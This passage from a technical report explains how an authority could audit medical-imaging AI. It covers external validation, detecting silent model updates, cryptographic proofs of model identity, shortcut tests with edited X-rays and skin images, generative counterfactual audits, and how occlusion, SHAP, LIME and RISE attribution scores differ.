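Even with accurate labels, a tool's score depends on what counts as a case. In *Diagnostic Performance of Different AI Tools for Chest Radiography*, a comparison of two commercial products, radiologists confirmed 3,573 abnormalities on CT scans, which show far more detail than X-rays. They could see only 1,981 (55%) of these on the matching X-rays. A tool that found 80% of the visible abnormalities and none of the others would score 80% if only visible abnormalities counted as cases, but 44% if all the confirmed ones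 did. The authority therefore has to use the same definition as the claim it is testing, or explain why that definition is unsuitable.

Hospitals also differ in their patients, their machines and the way they position people for an X-ray. If all the test images come from one university hospital, the result may not apply to a small clinic. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* simulated the monitoring of two commercial chest X-ray tools in the UK, using images selected to cover differences in age, sex, inpatient status, the angle of the X-ray, season and visible image defects. Selecting images this way gives small groups enough cases, but the authority must then weight each group by its real share of patients when it calculates an average.

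### A recent external validation

External validation means testing a finished system on patients from outside its development data. In *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system*, Basar, Seker and colleagues (2026) externally validated hChestXR, a product that carries the CE mark under EU medical device law. They tested it on X-rays of 940 adults from four hospitals in Turkey and Bulgaria, none of which had been used to develop the model, and kept the manufacturer's threshold of 0.50.

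All the patients had also had a CT scan, taken within two days of the X-ray for conditions that change quickly. Radiologists confirmed each abnormality on the CT scan and then judged whether it was visible on the X-ray, without seeing the software's output. A detection counted only if the software named the right abnormality and drew a box in the right place.

The category closest to pneumonia was consolidation or opacity. The software found 133 of 172 cases, a sensitivity of 77%, with a 95% interval from 71% to 83%. If a manufacturer had claimed 90% sensitivity under the same definition, this result would be strong evidence against the claim. Specificity was 82%, with 141 false alarms, slightly more than the 133 correct detections. For pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, sensitivity was 90%, but with only 21 cases the interval ran from 71% to 97%.

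Sensitivity for consolidation also varied by hospital, from 43% to 86%. The lowest figure came from a hospital with only 14 cases, so it corresponds to 6 detections, with a 95% interval of roughly 21% to 67%. The software may well perform worse there, but 14 cases cannot show by how much or why. Basar and colleagues list differences in patients, equipment and image processing as possible reasons. Software that has learned a shortcut, such as relying on a hospital's marker, can also perform poorly at other hospitals.

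The study has limits that would matter to an authority. Doctors order CT scans mainly for patients with more serious or unclear symptoms, so disease was probably more common in this group than among all patients who have a chest X-ray, which would raise the share of alarms that are correct. In the study, 18% of patients had consolidation and about half the alarms were correct. If only 5% had it, about 18% of alarms would be correct at the same sensitivity and specificity. Local teams also reached the diagnoses by consensus, so nobody measured how often two radiologists would have disagreed about what was visible.

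Basar and colleagues had only yes-or-no outputs, so they could not examine other thresholds or check whether reported probabilities were accurate. An authority testing the pneumonia model could do both, because that model outputs probabilities. If these are accurate, roughly 70% of patients given a probability of about 0.70 should have pneumonia.

### Is it the system that patients meet?

A test result applies only to the version that produced the outputs. A provider can update cloud software overnight, and two hospitals may run different versions or thresholds. An authority that uses the powers described above to obtain its sample independently is less likely to receive a specially prepared copy, but it still does not know whether other hospitals use the same version.

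A provider who knows a test in advance can tune the system or its explanations to that test. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this risk with the Volkswagen emissions scandal of 2015. Authorities therefore have good reason to keep their test images confidential and to replace them between audits. Cen and Alur also give a statistical reason for replacing them: reusing the same data in successive audits invalidates the usual error rates.

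The authority can detect updates by submitting the same set of X-rays every month and comparing the probabilities with its earlier records. A diagnostic model normally gives the same output for the same image, apart from tiny rounding differences between computers, so a larger shift means that the weights, the image processing or some other part of the system has changed. Identical outputs are weaker evidence that the system has not changed, because an update may affect only images that the authority did not submit.

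An auditor with a reference copy of the approved model can make a more direct comparison. Researchers have developed such tests for language models, which companies often sell through a remote service. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) tests the null hypothesis that the remote model behaves identically to a copy the auditor fully controls. *API-TAIL* (2026) addresses the case where a company sends only some requests to a cheaper model. If the company diverts 1% of requests at random, an auditor who sends 300 has about a 5% chance of missing every diverted one, by the same arithmetic as for rare failures.

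*API-TAIL* also notes that an honest company may run the right model with settings that differ from the auditor's, in which case a simple comparison would wrongly indicate a substitution. The same problem applies to medical software, where a hospital's system might adjust the contrast of each X-ray before passing it to the pneumonia model. The authority would need to reproduce such steps before accusing anyone of switching models.

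### When is an updated system still the same?

The legal answer to this question differs from the statistical one. Under Article 3(23) of the AI Act, a "substantial modification" is a change after sale that the provider did not plan in the initial conformity assessment and that affects compliance with the high-risk requirements, or any change to the intended purpose for which the system was assessed. According to Recital 128, a system changed in this way counts as a new one and needs a new assessment. Changes that the provider planned and assessed in advance do not require a new assessment.

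*High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (Ferrario, 2026) describes a case in which it is hard to tell whether a system has been substantially modified. A provider sells software that sorts emergency patients by priority. During an outbreak of respiratory disease, it retrains the model nightly for about a month, adds fairness constraints and changes the explanations, while hospital engineers make their own changes. Accuracy remains stable and the provider insists that the system is the same, but many clinicians think it needs a full reassessment. Article 96 of the AI Act requires the Commission to issue guidelines on substantial modification, which may settle some of these disputes.

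Planned changes can make an audit result outdated even when the system is legally the same. If the provider of the pneumonia model had planned for regular retraining, the retrained model could legally be the same system with entirely different weights. The authority's earlier figure of 90% would then describe a model no longer used on patients, and the authority would have to repeat the test whatever the legal status of the update.

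The law is less clear about when two systems on sale at the same time count as the same system. Ferrario finds no criterion for this in the AI Act. This matters if an authority finds a fault in one system and has to decide whether a correction should also cover another sold under a different name. Medical device law has a concept of equivalence, but it applies to whole products, not to the AI inside them.

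Ferrario proposes treating two systems as identical if they have the same function, must meet the same requirements and meet them to the same degree. This criterion could help an authority decide which systems an order should cover. But it is too loose to justify applying one system's test results to another, since two models with the same overall sensitivity can miss different patients.

### Logs and cryptographic proofs

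Logs can help an authority compare a system's outputs in daily use with its outputs in testing. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) note in *Can AI be Auditable?* that the AI Act requires technical documentation and logs for high-risk systems, but that poor record-keeping and a lack of standard tools still hamper audits. For the pneumonia model, a useful log entry would contain the time, the software version, the threshold, the output and a reference to the X-ray. The authority could then resubmit that X-ray to its own copy of the model and check whether the outputs match. This comparison is reliable only if the people who can edit the log are trustworthy.

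If the software runs on a hospital's own computers, the authority can check the version with a hash, a short string that a standard program calculates from a file. In practice, any change to the file changes the hash. Matching hashes therefore show that the installed model is identical to the tested copy, without anyone having to read the weights. The hospital's threshold and image processing need separate checks.

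Cloud software is harder because the file stays with the provider. Scaramuzza and colleagues propose zero-knowledge proofs, which are cryptographic proofs that let one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. The provider first commits to a model by publishing a hash of its weights and the other data needed to run it. Software converts the model's calculations into additions and multiplications, and uses lookup tables for steps that do not fit this form. For a given X-ray, the provider then generates a proof that the committed model produced the reported probability, which the authority can verify without seeing the weights.

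The method works on small models. For five versions of MobileNet-v2, a compact image-recognition network with 0.4 to 3.5 million weights, each proof took just under eight seconds on a workstation. The times were nearly equal because the software padded all five calculations to the same size. Generating a proof is still far slower than running the model alone, so the method suits occasional audits better than checking every scan in a busy hospital. The proofs cover a version of the model with rounded numbers. Scaramuzza and colleagues put the rounding error at up to 0.1%, which could change the result for a patient whose probability is almost exactly at the threshold.

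A valid proof establishes which model produced an output, but the authority still needs a sample of patients to learn whether that model is accurate. A dishonest provider could also generate proofs with the audited model while using a different model to serve hospitals. Scaramuzza and colleagues call this the "deployment integrity gap". They suggest closing it with secure hardware that reports which software is running, signed records of every model file the service loads, or a tamper-evident chain that ties each output sent to a hospital to the committed model.

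## How do controlled input changes reveal what a model relies on?

An auditor can test whether the pneumonia model responds to the opacity, the marker or both by changing one feature of an X-ray, holding the rest fixed, and submitting both versions. If the probability changes, the feature influences the output for that image. A drug trial needs many patients because no two are alike, but this test can use a single X-ray because the two versions differ only in the changed feature.

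### Four versions of one X-ray

Suppose an auditor prepares four versions of an X-ray, and the model returns these invented probabilities:

| | No marker | Marker |
|---|---|---|
| No opacity | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Opacity | 0.40 | 0.90 |

Adding the marker raises the probability by 0.40 if the lungs are clear and by 0.50 if there is an opacity. Adding the opacity raises it by 0.30 without the marker and by 0.40 with it. Both features influence the output, but the marker has the larger average effect, 0.45 against 0.35 for the opacity.

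Together, the two features raise the probability by 0.80, but their separate effects add up to 0.70. The remaining 0.10 is the interaction, the extra effect that each feature has when the other is present. An auditor who only painted the marker out of an X-ray that shows an opacity would measure an effect of 0.50, and would not learn that the marker has a smaller effect in patients with clear lungs.

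If the hospital flags patients who score 0.50 or higher, this model flags a patient with clear lungs and a marker but misses one with an opacity and no marker.

The auditor needs all four versions because one feature can mask another. Suppose a different model outputs 0.90 whenever either feature is present. If an X-ray has both an opacity and the marker, painting out the marker would not change the output, and the auditor might conclude that the marker has no influence. The auditor could correct that mistake by testing the version with only the marker, which also gets 0.90.

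Effects are hard to see in probabilities near 0 or 1, so researchers often use odds, the probability divided by one minus the probability. In the table, the marker multiplies the odds by 9 if the lungs are clear (from 1/9 to 1) and by 13.5 if there is an opacity (from 2/3 to 9). Many papers report the natural logarithm of the odds, called the log odds. Log odds of 0 correspond to a probability of 0.50, and each increase of 2.3 multiplies the odds by about 10.

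A result for one X-ray may not hold for another. The auditor should repeat the comparison on a random sample of patients and report the average effect, its range and the number of patients whose result crossed the threshold.

### Models that recognise the hospital

The hospital marker in the running example has a real precedent. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. The labels recorded pneumonia in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, but only 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% of those from Indiana University's network.

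They measured performance by the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen image with the disease scores higher than a randomly chosen image without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A model trained on images from both Mount Sinai and NIH had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the two hospitals combined, but only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone. The combined figure was higher because ranking Mount Sinai patients above NIH patients also raised it. Ranking patients only by hospital would have given an AUC of 0.861.

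A separate network could identify the hospital for more than 99.9% of the images from Mount Sinai and the NIH. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to show left or right, but the network could identify the hospital without it. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, about 36 regions on average were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. An auditor could therefore paint out the marker, see no change in the output, and wrongly conclude that the hospital made no difference to a model that relies heavily on it.

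Even if a network can recognise which hospital an image came from, a pneumonia model may not use this information. Zech and colleagues tested whether it does by changing the training data. They assembled training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital and 5% with pneumonia, and varied only how the pneumonia cases were split between the hospitals. With an even split, the AUC was 0.739 on new images from the two hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana. With nearly all the cases at Mount Sinai, it rose to 0.899 on the two hospitals' images and fell to 0.641 on Indiana's. The Indiana figures are imprecise because the data included only 39 pneumonia cases, but the pattern is what one would expect if the models had learned to use the hospital as a shortcut. To repeat this experiment, an authority would need outside-the-box access to the provider's training data and code.

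### Adding or removing a feature

With black-box access, the simplest test uses pairs of images that differ in one feature. Doctors often mark suspicious moles with violet ink before surgery, so a skin cancer classifier might learn to associate the ink with melanoma. Winkler and colleagues tested this in *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019), using a classifier approved as a medical device in Europe. They compared images of 130 lesions, 107 benign and 23 melanomas, with and without ink.

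The classifier wrongly flagged 17 of the 107 benign lesions without ink and 58 with ink, so its specificity fell from 84% to 46%. It detected 22 of the 23 melanomas without ink and all 23 with ink, so an authority that measured only sensitivity would have seen a slight improvement.

The researchers also cropped the images to remove the ink, and false alarms fell to 3. The unmarked images had produced 17, so cropping must have removed something else that influenced the output, perhaps hair or other features of the surrounding skin. An auditor who compared only the inked and cropped images would have blamed the ink for 55 extra false alarms, when the better comparison, between inked and unmarked images, gives 41.

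Paired tests need only the model's outputs and a way to make the pairs. For skin images, an auditor can photograph the same mole before and after drawing on it. For X-rays, an auditor would normally edit the marker digitally, because a second X-ray would expose the patient to more radiation for no medical benefit. The model may respond to the edit itself, such as a black rectangle covering the marker. To check for this, the auditor can place an identical rectangle in another corner and see whether the probability changes as much.

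An edit can also change parts of the input that the auditor did not touch. Some software adjusts the contrast of the whole image before the model receives it, so removing a bright letter could change the brightness of the lungs. The letter would still influence the output, but through the contrast adjustment. The provider would then need to correct that step rather than retrain the model.

Opacities are harder to edit than markers because disease can also blur the outline of the heart or diaphragm. Comparing X-rays of one patient before and after recovery would avoid artificial edits, but the patient's position and medical equipment may change too. Zech and colleagues mention a similar problem with pneumothorax (a collapsed lung). Doctors treat it with a chest tube, so a model may learn to detect the tube. An X-ray without a collapsed lung will usually lack the tube as well.

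### Covering parts of the image

An auditor who does not know which feature to change can cover one part of the image at a time. Researchers also use this method to score every region, which makes it a form of attribution. It works best when the relevant information is all in one part of the image.

In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) studied information that is spread across the image. They trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race, which radiologists generally believed could not be done from an X-ray. On chest X-rays the networks' AUC was between 0.91 and 0.99, including on datasets not used in training. Predicting race from body-mass index alone gave an AUC of only 0.55, and using a combination of age, sex, disease and body build gave about 0.65, so these factors did not explain the networks' performance.

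To find which part of the X-ray revealed race, the researchers then divided each image into a grid of nine squares. The model could still predict race when any one square was removed, and in most cases it did nearly as well with a single square as with the whole image. When they covered the regions that saliency maps had highlighted, the AUC fell but stayed at 0.67 or above. An auditor who covered one region at a time and saw little change could easily conclude that the model wasn't using race, even though the rest of the image still contained enough information to predict it.

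The study showed that networks can recover race from an X-ray, but not that diagnostic models use it. The explanation may also differ between types of scan. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* (2022) reports that predictions of race from heart ultrasound were less accurate, did not transfer well to other institutions, and appeared to depend on other characteristics that differ between racial groups. Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues found in *Bias in vital signs?* (2025) that models can also learn race or ethnicity from vital signs alone.

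To test whether the pneumonia model uses race, an auditor would have to change the racial information in an X-ray and nothing else. Nobody knows how to do this, because no one has identified which pixels contain that information. The authority can still compare error rates between groups, which would show whether the model performs unequally but not why.

Covering part of an image can also change the output even when the model does not rely on that part. If the training images contained no grey squares, a model's output for an X-ray with a grey square over one lung may be poor evidence of how it handles real patients. Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) warn in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* that such changes may produce inputs outside the training distribution, and that different replacement values can give different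 results. An auditor could repeat the test with a black square, a blurred square and a patch of nearby tissue. If only the black square changes the output, the model is probably responding to the square itself.

### Swapping parts and backgrounds

An auditor can replace a region of an X-ray with the same region from another X-ray instead of covering it. For example, they could paste the lungs from one hospital's X-ray into an X-ray from another hospital. If the model's predicted probability depends on which hospital the area around the lungs came from, the model relies on something outside the lungs.

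Swapping the surroundings of the lungs between images from different hospitals requires an accurate outline of the lungs, and the combined parts may not fit. Ribs can end abruptly at the join, or a small heart can sit between large lungs. To measure the effect of such defects, the auditor can also swap surroundings between patients at the same hospital. These images have similar joins but no change of hospital, so any additional effect in the swaps between hospitals is more likely to come from the hospital.

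A background swap can be hard to interpret, as research on brain scans shows. Akter and colleagues used a public dataset of 3,064 MRI images from 233 patients with three types of brain tumour, and their standard network named the type correctly in 93.6% of cases. But earlier researchers had shown that information outside the tumour, such as anatomy and which slice of the scan was chosen, also predicts its type, so Akter and colleagues do not treat the high accuracy as evidence that the network relies mainly on the tumour. Slice selection is clearly a shortcut, but anatomy is partly legitimate evidence, since pituitary tumours grow in the pituitary gland. Pasting one into another part of the brain would create a scan that no real patient could have.

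In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) used smaller swaps to study COVID-19 models. Early in the pandemic, several research groups had trained models on positive X-rays from one source and negative X-rays from another, so any difference between the sources predicted the label. DeGrave and colleagues reproduced this design with 408 positive images, many of them from figures in scientific papers, and 112,120 negative images from one American hospital. They built a second dataset from hospitals in one region of Spain. On new images from the training sources, the AUC was about 0.99 for both datasets, but it fell to 0.70 and 0.76 when they tested each model on the other dataset.

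The letters that mark left or right on the X-rays differed in style between the sources. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee swapped these letters between a positive and a negative X-ray. For the negative image, the log odds of COVID-19 rose from −13.86 to −0.01, so the probability rose from about one in a million to almost 50%. For the positive image, the log odds fell from 10.00 to 4.37, which is also a large change, but software that rounds probabilities to two decimal places would show only a fall from 1.00 to 0.99. An authority should therefore ask for unrounded outputs.

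As a control, the researchers swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. No more than about 5 in 1,000 had as large an effect as the letters, so pasting alone cannot explain the result. In another test, the researchers moved the shoulders in a negative image to the top corners, where shoulders tended to appear in positive images. This raised the log odds of a positive diagnosis by about 6.5, again more than almost all random patches did, but the probability remained below 1%, so the diagnosis for that patient did not change.

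Controlled changes remain useful even if a model performs well at new hospitals, because some shortcuts work there too. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee found that networks could identify a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam with an AUC of about 0.95 or more on images from the other dataset. If COVID-19 were more common in men at every test hospital, a model could use sex as a shortcut and still pass external validation.

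### Images made by a generative model

An auditor can edit a letter by hand, but not the texture of a lung or the pattern of pigment in a mole in a medical image. Generative models can alter these features while keeping the image fairly realistic. Researchers use them to make counterfactual images, which are altered versions of a real image that get a different output from the model under test.

How the researchers train the generator determines what the images can show. In the COVID-19 study, the generator learned to make negative X-rays look positive and positive ones look negative. It changed the lungs, but also the side markers and the edges of the image, which revealed how the two collections differed. The researchers had trained the generator without the diagnostic model, so they had to test whether the changes affected that model. The model usually assigned the altered images to the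 opposite class, so at least some of the changes mattered, but the test did not identify which ones.

### The dermatology audit

DeGrave, Cai and colleagues later audited skin cancer classifiers by training the generator against each classifier directly, then asking doctors to describe what had changed. Their audit is the closest existing example of what an authority could do. They released it as a preprint in May 2023, titled *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, and published the final version that December as *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI*.

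The researchers audited five classifiers that distinguish melanomas from harmless lesions. Two came from the phone apps Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection. ModelDerm 2018 was an academic classifier, and a later version was approved for use in Europe. DeepDerm reproduced a well-known academic classifier, and SIIM-ISIC was a smaller version of a competition winner. The researchers used 20,260 dermoscopic images, which doctors take through a magnifying instrument, and 889 ordinary clinical photographs.

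The researchers trained a separate generator for each classifier and each type of image, ten in all. Training rewarded each generator for producing images that met three requirements. The images had to pass as real to a second network trained to tell real images from generated ones. They had to make the classifier give a chosen output. They also had to stay close enough to the original for the generator to approximately reconstruct it. Each generator took between a week and a month to train on one graphics card.

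The generator produced a benign and a malignant version of each lesion. Comparing these two versions with each other, rather than with the original photograph, reduced the risk of mistaking the generator's own defects for features the classifier used. If the generator blurred every image slightly, for example, both versions would be blurred.

The researchers discarded any pair that the classifier did not place on opposite sides of its threshold, and two dermatologists rejected images with visible defects. This left 192 original images that had passed for all five classifiers, giving 960 pairs. The same two dermatologists then examined the pairs in random order, without knowing which classifier had produced a pair or which version it considered malignant. They said which version looked more like melanoma and described every difference they noticed, using their own words for the first 100 pairs.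 The researchers grouped these descriptions into a list for the remaining pairs, but the dermatologists could still add new terms. Twenty pairs took about half an hour, so the whole set would have taken each dermatologist about 24 hours.

Darker pigment in the lesion was the most common difference for every classifier. It usually appeared in the malignant version, except when ModelDerm was tested on dermoscopic images, a type absent from its training data. Dermatologists also associate darker pigment with malignancy. Several classifiers also responded to irregular pigment patterns and the number of colours, which dermatologists use too.

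Other differences had doubtful medical value. For Scanoma and ModelDerm, the benign versions had more textured skin around the lesion. Hair and a pink tint also influenced some classifiers, in directions that varied with the classifier or type of image. In the clinical photographs, the malignant versions consistently had darker surrounding skin. The researchers could not tell whether this came from skin tone or lighting, because the generator can change both together. An authority could investigate by photographing the same patients under different lights and comparing error rates across skin tones.

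Scanoma agreed most closely with the dermatologists about which version looked malignant, but other classifiers were more accurate. A classifier that responds to the features experts expect can therefore diagnose less accurately than one that does not.

DeGrave and colleagues checked one of these findings without the generator by shifting the colour of all 20,260 dermoscopic images and recording each classifier's output. Making the images pinker moved DeepDerm's outputs towards benign and Scanoma's towards malignant, which matched the dermatologists' descriptions. Average output changed most for DeepDerm, by 0.17, although the dermatologists had noticed a pinker background most often in the pairs for SIIM-ISIC. How often a feature appears in counterfactuals is therefore a poor measure of how strongly it affects the output.

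The researchers could not make similar checks for most other features, because no tool can reliably add, for example, an irregular pigment pattern without changing anything else. The evidence for those features depends on the generator, which may change a harmless feature along with an influential one, although the researchers modified the training method to discourage this. The dermatologists could report only what they saw and were able to describe, and they may have missed features that were rare in the images.

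Doctors may also accept a generated image that is medically impossible. *When expertise fails*, a 2026 study of whether people with different levels of dermatological experience can recognise AI-generated images, cites a review that found no standard test for whether such images are biologically valid or only look plausible. It would be sensible for auditors to confirm each important finding on real images.

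### What an authority could copy

This audit required more than access to inputs and outputs, because the researchers needed gradients from the classifiers, and therefore their weights, to train the generators. The audit left out other well-known classifiers whose developers declined to provide weights. For the two phone apps, the researchers extracted the weights from the Android installation files. An authority might be able to do the same with software installed on a hospital's own computers.

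The approach could also work for X-rays. Stanford's AI institute, HAI, names radiology and pathology as possible uses. In the Allen School's *More than skin deep* (2024), audit co-lead Su-In Lee suggests radiology and ophthalmology. The COVID-19 study supports this, since its generator altered side markers although no one had specified them.

For the pneumonia model, an authority with the weights could train a generator on X-rays from several hospitals and ask two radiologists to describe the differences between the pairs. If they often reported a change in the corner letters, the authority could then test whether the model relies on them. It would paint out or swap the letters on a large sample of real X-rays and submit the images through an ordinary user account, with random patches as a control. The provider could repeat this second test and dispute its details without having to trust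 the generator.

Without the weights, the authority can still run the second test, but it has to guess which features to change. Earlier cases suggest candidates such as markers, image borders, the patient's position, medical devices and contrast. The authority could also train a generator against its own model and submit the resulting images to the provider's system. Those images may not change the provider's output, but the authority would see this when it compared the probabilities.

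## How do attribution methods score parts of an input?

An auditor has to suspect that the marker affects the output before testing it with a controlled input change. Attribution methods don't require a prior suspicion, because they score every part of the image. But each method defines a contribution differently, so two correct calculations for the same X-ray can give different scores.

The invented outputs from the previous section are enough to show this. The model reports 0.10 for an X-ray with neither feature, 0.40 with only the opacity, 0.50 with only the marker and 0.90 with both. One formula reproduces all four:

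*f* = 0.1 + 0.3*O* + 0.4*M* + 0.1*OM*

Here *O* is 1 if the opacity is present and 0 otherwise, and *M* is the same for the marker. The last term is the interaction of 0.1. The X-ray being explained has both features, and the methods differ mainly in how they assign that 0.1.

Attribution methods also differ in the access they need. An authority with black-box access can use occlusion, Shapley sampling, LIME and RISE. Gradients, Grad-CAM and the maps for transformers require access to the model's internals.

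### Occlusion

Occlusion turns the method of covering part of the image, described above, into a score for each region. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across photographs and recorded the probability of the correct label at each position. The score of a region *R* is

score(*R*) = *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* with *R* covered)

Covering the opacity lowers the pneumonia model's output from 0.90 to 0.50, so the opacity scores 0.40. Covering only the marker instead lowers the output to 0.40, so the marker scores 0.50. The scores add up to 0.90, although the two features together raised the output by only 0.80. Occlusion counts the interaction between them twice, because covering either feature removes it.

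The auditor has to choose the size of the square, how far to move it each time and what to fill it with. If the model has several outputs, the auditor also has to choose which one to track. In one of Zeiler and Fergus's photographs, covering a Pomeranian's face but not its ball made "tennis ball" the most probable label. A map would highlight the face if it tracked "Pomeranian" but not if it tracked "tennis ball". Similarly, if a model reports both pneumonia and heart failure, the auditor needs a separate map for each.

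### Shapley values and SHAP

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a group's joint earnings among the members. Several researchers had applied it to predictions before *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) brought that earlier work and other attribution methods into one framework, called SHAP.

The calculation starts from a baseline image without the features, adds the features one at a time and records how much the output rises at each step. It then averages over every possible order. With two features there are only two orders:

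| Order | Rise from opacity | Rise from marker |
|---|---|---|
| Opacity first | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Marker first | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.35 | 0.45 |

The Shapley values add up to 0.80, exactly the rise over the baseline, because each feature gets half of the interaction. For *n* features, the value of feature *i* is

φ*ᵢ* = Σ [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*f*(*S* with *i*) − *f*(*S*)]

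The sum covers every set *S* of features that leaves out *i*, and |*S*| is the number of features in *S*. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*, which is one half for each set in the example. The second bracket is the rise when *i* joins *S*.

Lundberg and Lee prove that, among methods that explain an output as a sum of feature scores, only Shapley values have all three of the following properties. The scores plus the baseline output equal the model's output. A feature that is absent from the image scores zero. If the model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before in every combination with other features, that feature's score does not fall. Occlusion lacks the first property here, since 0.10 plus 0.90 is 1.00, not 0.90.

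The occlusion scores still correctly measure how this patient's result would change if one feature were removed. An authority considering whether to make the provider crop out the marker needs to know that the probability would fall by 0.50. The Shapley value of 0.45 does not correspond to any single edit, because removing the marker lowers the output by 0.50 when an opacity is present and by 0.40 when it is not. The Shapley value is more useful for dividing the total among the features, and by this measure the marker accounts for 0.45 of the 0.80 rise, or 56%.

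With *n* regions, an exact calculation needs an output for each of 2*ⁿ* combinations, so software usually samples some of the orders at random. The scores from each order still add up to 0.80, but the split varies. A single order would give the opacity either 0.30 or 0.40, while the average over many orders settles near 0.35.

### LIME

LIME approximates the model's behaviour around one case with a much simpler model. In the version for images that Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe, software first divides the image into superpixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels. It makes many copies of the image, each with a random selection of superpixels greyed out, and submits them to the model. Each copy gets a weight that shrinks with its distance *D* from the original:

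π = exp(−*D*² / σ²)

The user sets the kernel width, σ, which determines how quickly the weight shrinks. The software then fits a linear model *g*, which has one coefficient per superpixel and adds it whenever that superpixel is visible. The attributions are the coefficients that minimise the weighted squared error, Σ π(*f* − *g*)². To keep the result readable, Ribeiro and colleagues also limit how many superpixels may have a nonzero coefficient, to 10 in one example.

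A linear model has no interaction term, so it cannot match all four outputs of the pneumonia model, and the kernel width determines how closely it fits each one. If the four versions of the X-ray count equally, the coefficients are 0.35 and 0.45, the same as the Shapley values. If greying out one feature cuts a version's weight to a quarter, and greying out both cuts it to a sixteenth, the coefficients are 0.38 and 0.48. As the kernel gets narrower, the coefficients approach the occlusion scores of 0.40 and 0.50. Two auditors could therefore report different LIME scores for the same X-ray only because their software had different default settings.

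Lundberg and Lee worked out which weights make this kind of regression produce Shapley values for any number of regions. A copy with *k* of *n* regions visible gets a weight of (*n* − 1) / [C(*n*, *k*) × *k* × (*n* − *k*)], where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* regions. This version, Kernel SHAP, gives the most weight to copies with nearly all or nearly none of the regions visible, whereas LIME favours copies that are nearly intact. In an earlier paper, *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016), they found that the choice between these weightings significantly changes how non-linear effects are divided among features.

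The user must also decide whether to fit probabilities or log odds. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, points out that a linear model can predict any number, so it fits log odds more naturally, but its coefficients then don't describe changes in probability. The choice matters most when the model being explained is nearly certain. In the COVID-19 study above, swapping the side letters on a positive X-ray more than halved the log odds but barely changed the probability.

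LIME cannot represent a feature spread over the whole image. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a classifier that labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro", where no single patch is responsible. A pneumonia model that recognised a hospital by the contrast of its X-rays would present the same problem. Ribeiro and colleagues also suggest measuring how closely the linear model matches the outputs for the altered copies. An authority that receives a LIME map should ask for this figure, since a poor match means the scores describe the model poorly even near this one image.

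### RISE

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, score each pixel by the average output when that pixel stays visible:

score(pixel) = average of *f*(*x* × mask), over masks that keep the pixel

The software makes each mask by randomly switching the cells of a 7 by 7 grid on or off, enlarging the grid to the size of the image with soft edges, and shifting it by a random distance. Multiplying the image by the mask darkens the cells that are off. The soft edges avoid sharp artificial outlines that could affect the output, and the coarse grid requires fewer samples than switching pixels individually.

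In the pneumonia example, half the masks that keep the opacity also keep the marker, so the opacity scores (0.40 + 0.90) / 2, or 0.65. The marker scores (0.50 + 0.90) / 2, or 0.70. A region with no influence would score 0.475, the average of all four outputs, so a RISE score should be compared with that average, not with zero. The opacity scores 0.175 above the average and the marker 0.225 above it, which is half their Shapley values.

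Heatmaps can easily obscure how small the differences between scores are. Software often stretches the colour scale from the lowest to the highest score in an image, so some part will appear red even if all the scores are nearly equal. An authority should ask for the underlying scores.

The scores are also noisy if there are too few masks. For masks that keep the opacity, the output is either 0.40 or 0.90, with a standard deviation of 0.25. With 100 masks, about 50 keep the opacity, so the standard error of its score is 0.25 / √50, or about 0.035. The opacity's and marker's scores differ by only 0.05, so an auditor could easily rank them in the wrong order. With 4,000 masks, the standard error falls to about 0.006.

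### Choosing the baseline

Every calculation so far has assumed that removing a feature leaves an otherwise normal X-ray. In practice, the auditor has to choose what to put in its place. A black image is a common baseline for photographs, but healthy lungs are dark on an X-ray, and a white patch over them could look like an opacity. If the auditor covered the real opacity with white, the probability might not fall at all, in which case the opacity would score zero.

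Even a perfectly realistic baseline can hide the marker. The table gives the Shapley values for the same patient against three baselines:

| Baseline | Baseline output | Opacity | Marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear lungs, no marker | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| Clear lungs with marker | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Average over equal numbers of both | 0.30 | 0.375 | 0.225 |

In the second row, the marker is in both the patient's X-ray and the baseline, so it cannot explain any difference between their scores. A provider that compared each patient with healthy patients from the same hospital would get this result without intending to mislead. The map would correctly explain why the patient scored higher than those patients, but it would not show an authority whether the model uses the marker as a shortcut. The authority should therefore ask which images served as the baseline and request a second map with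 a baseline from another hospital.

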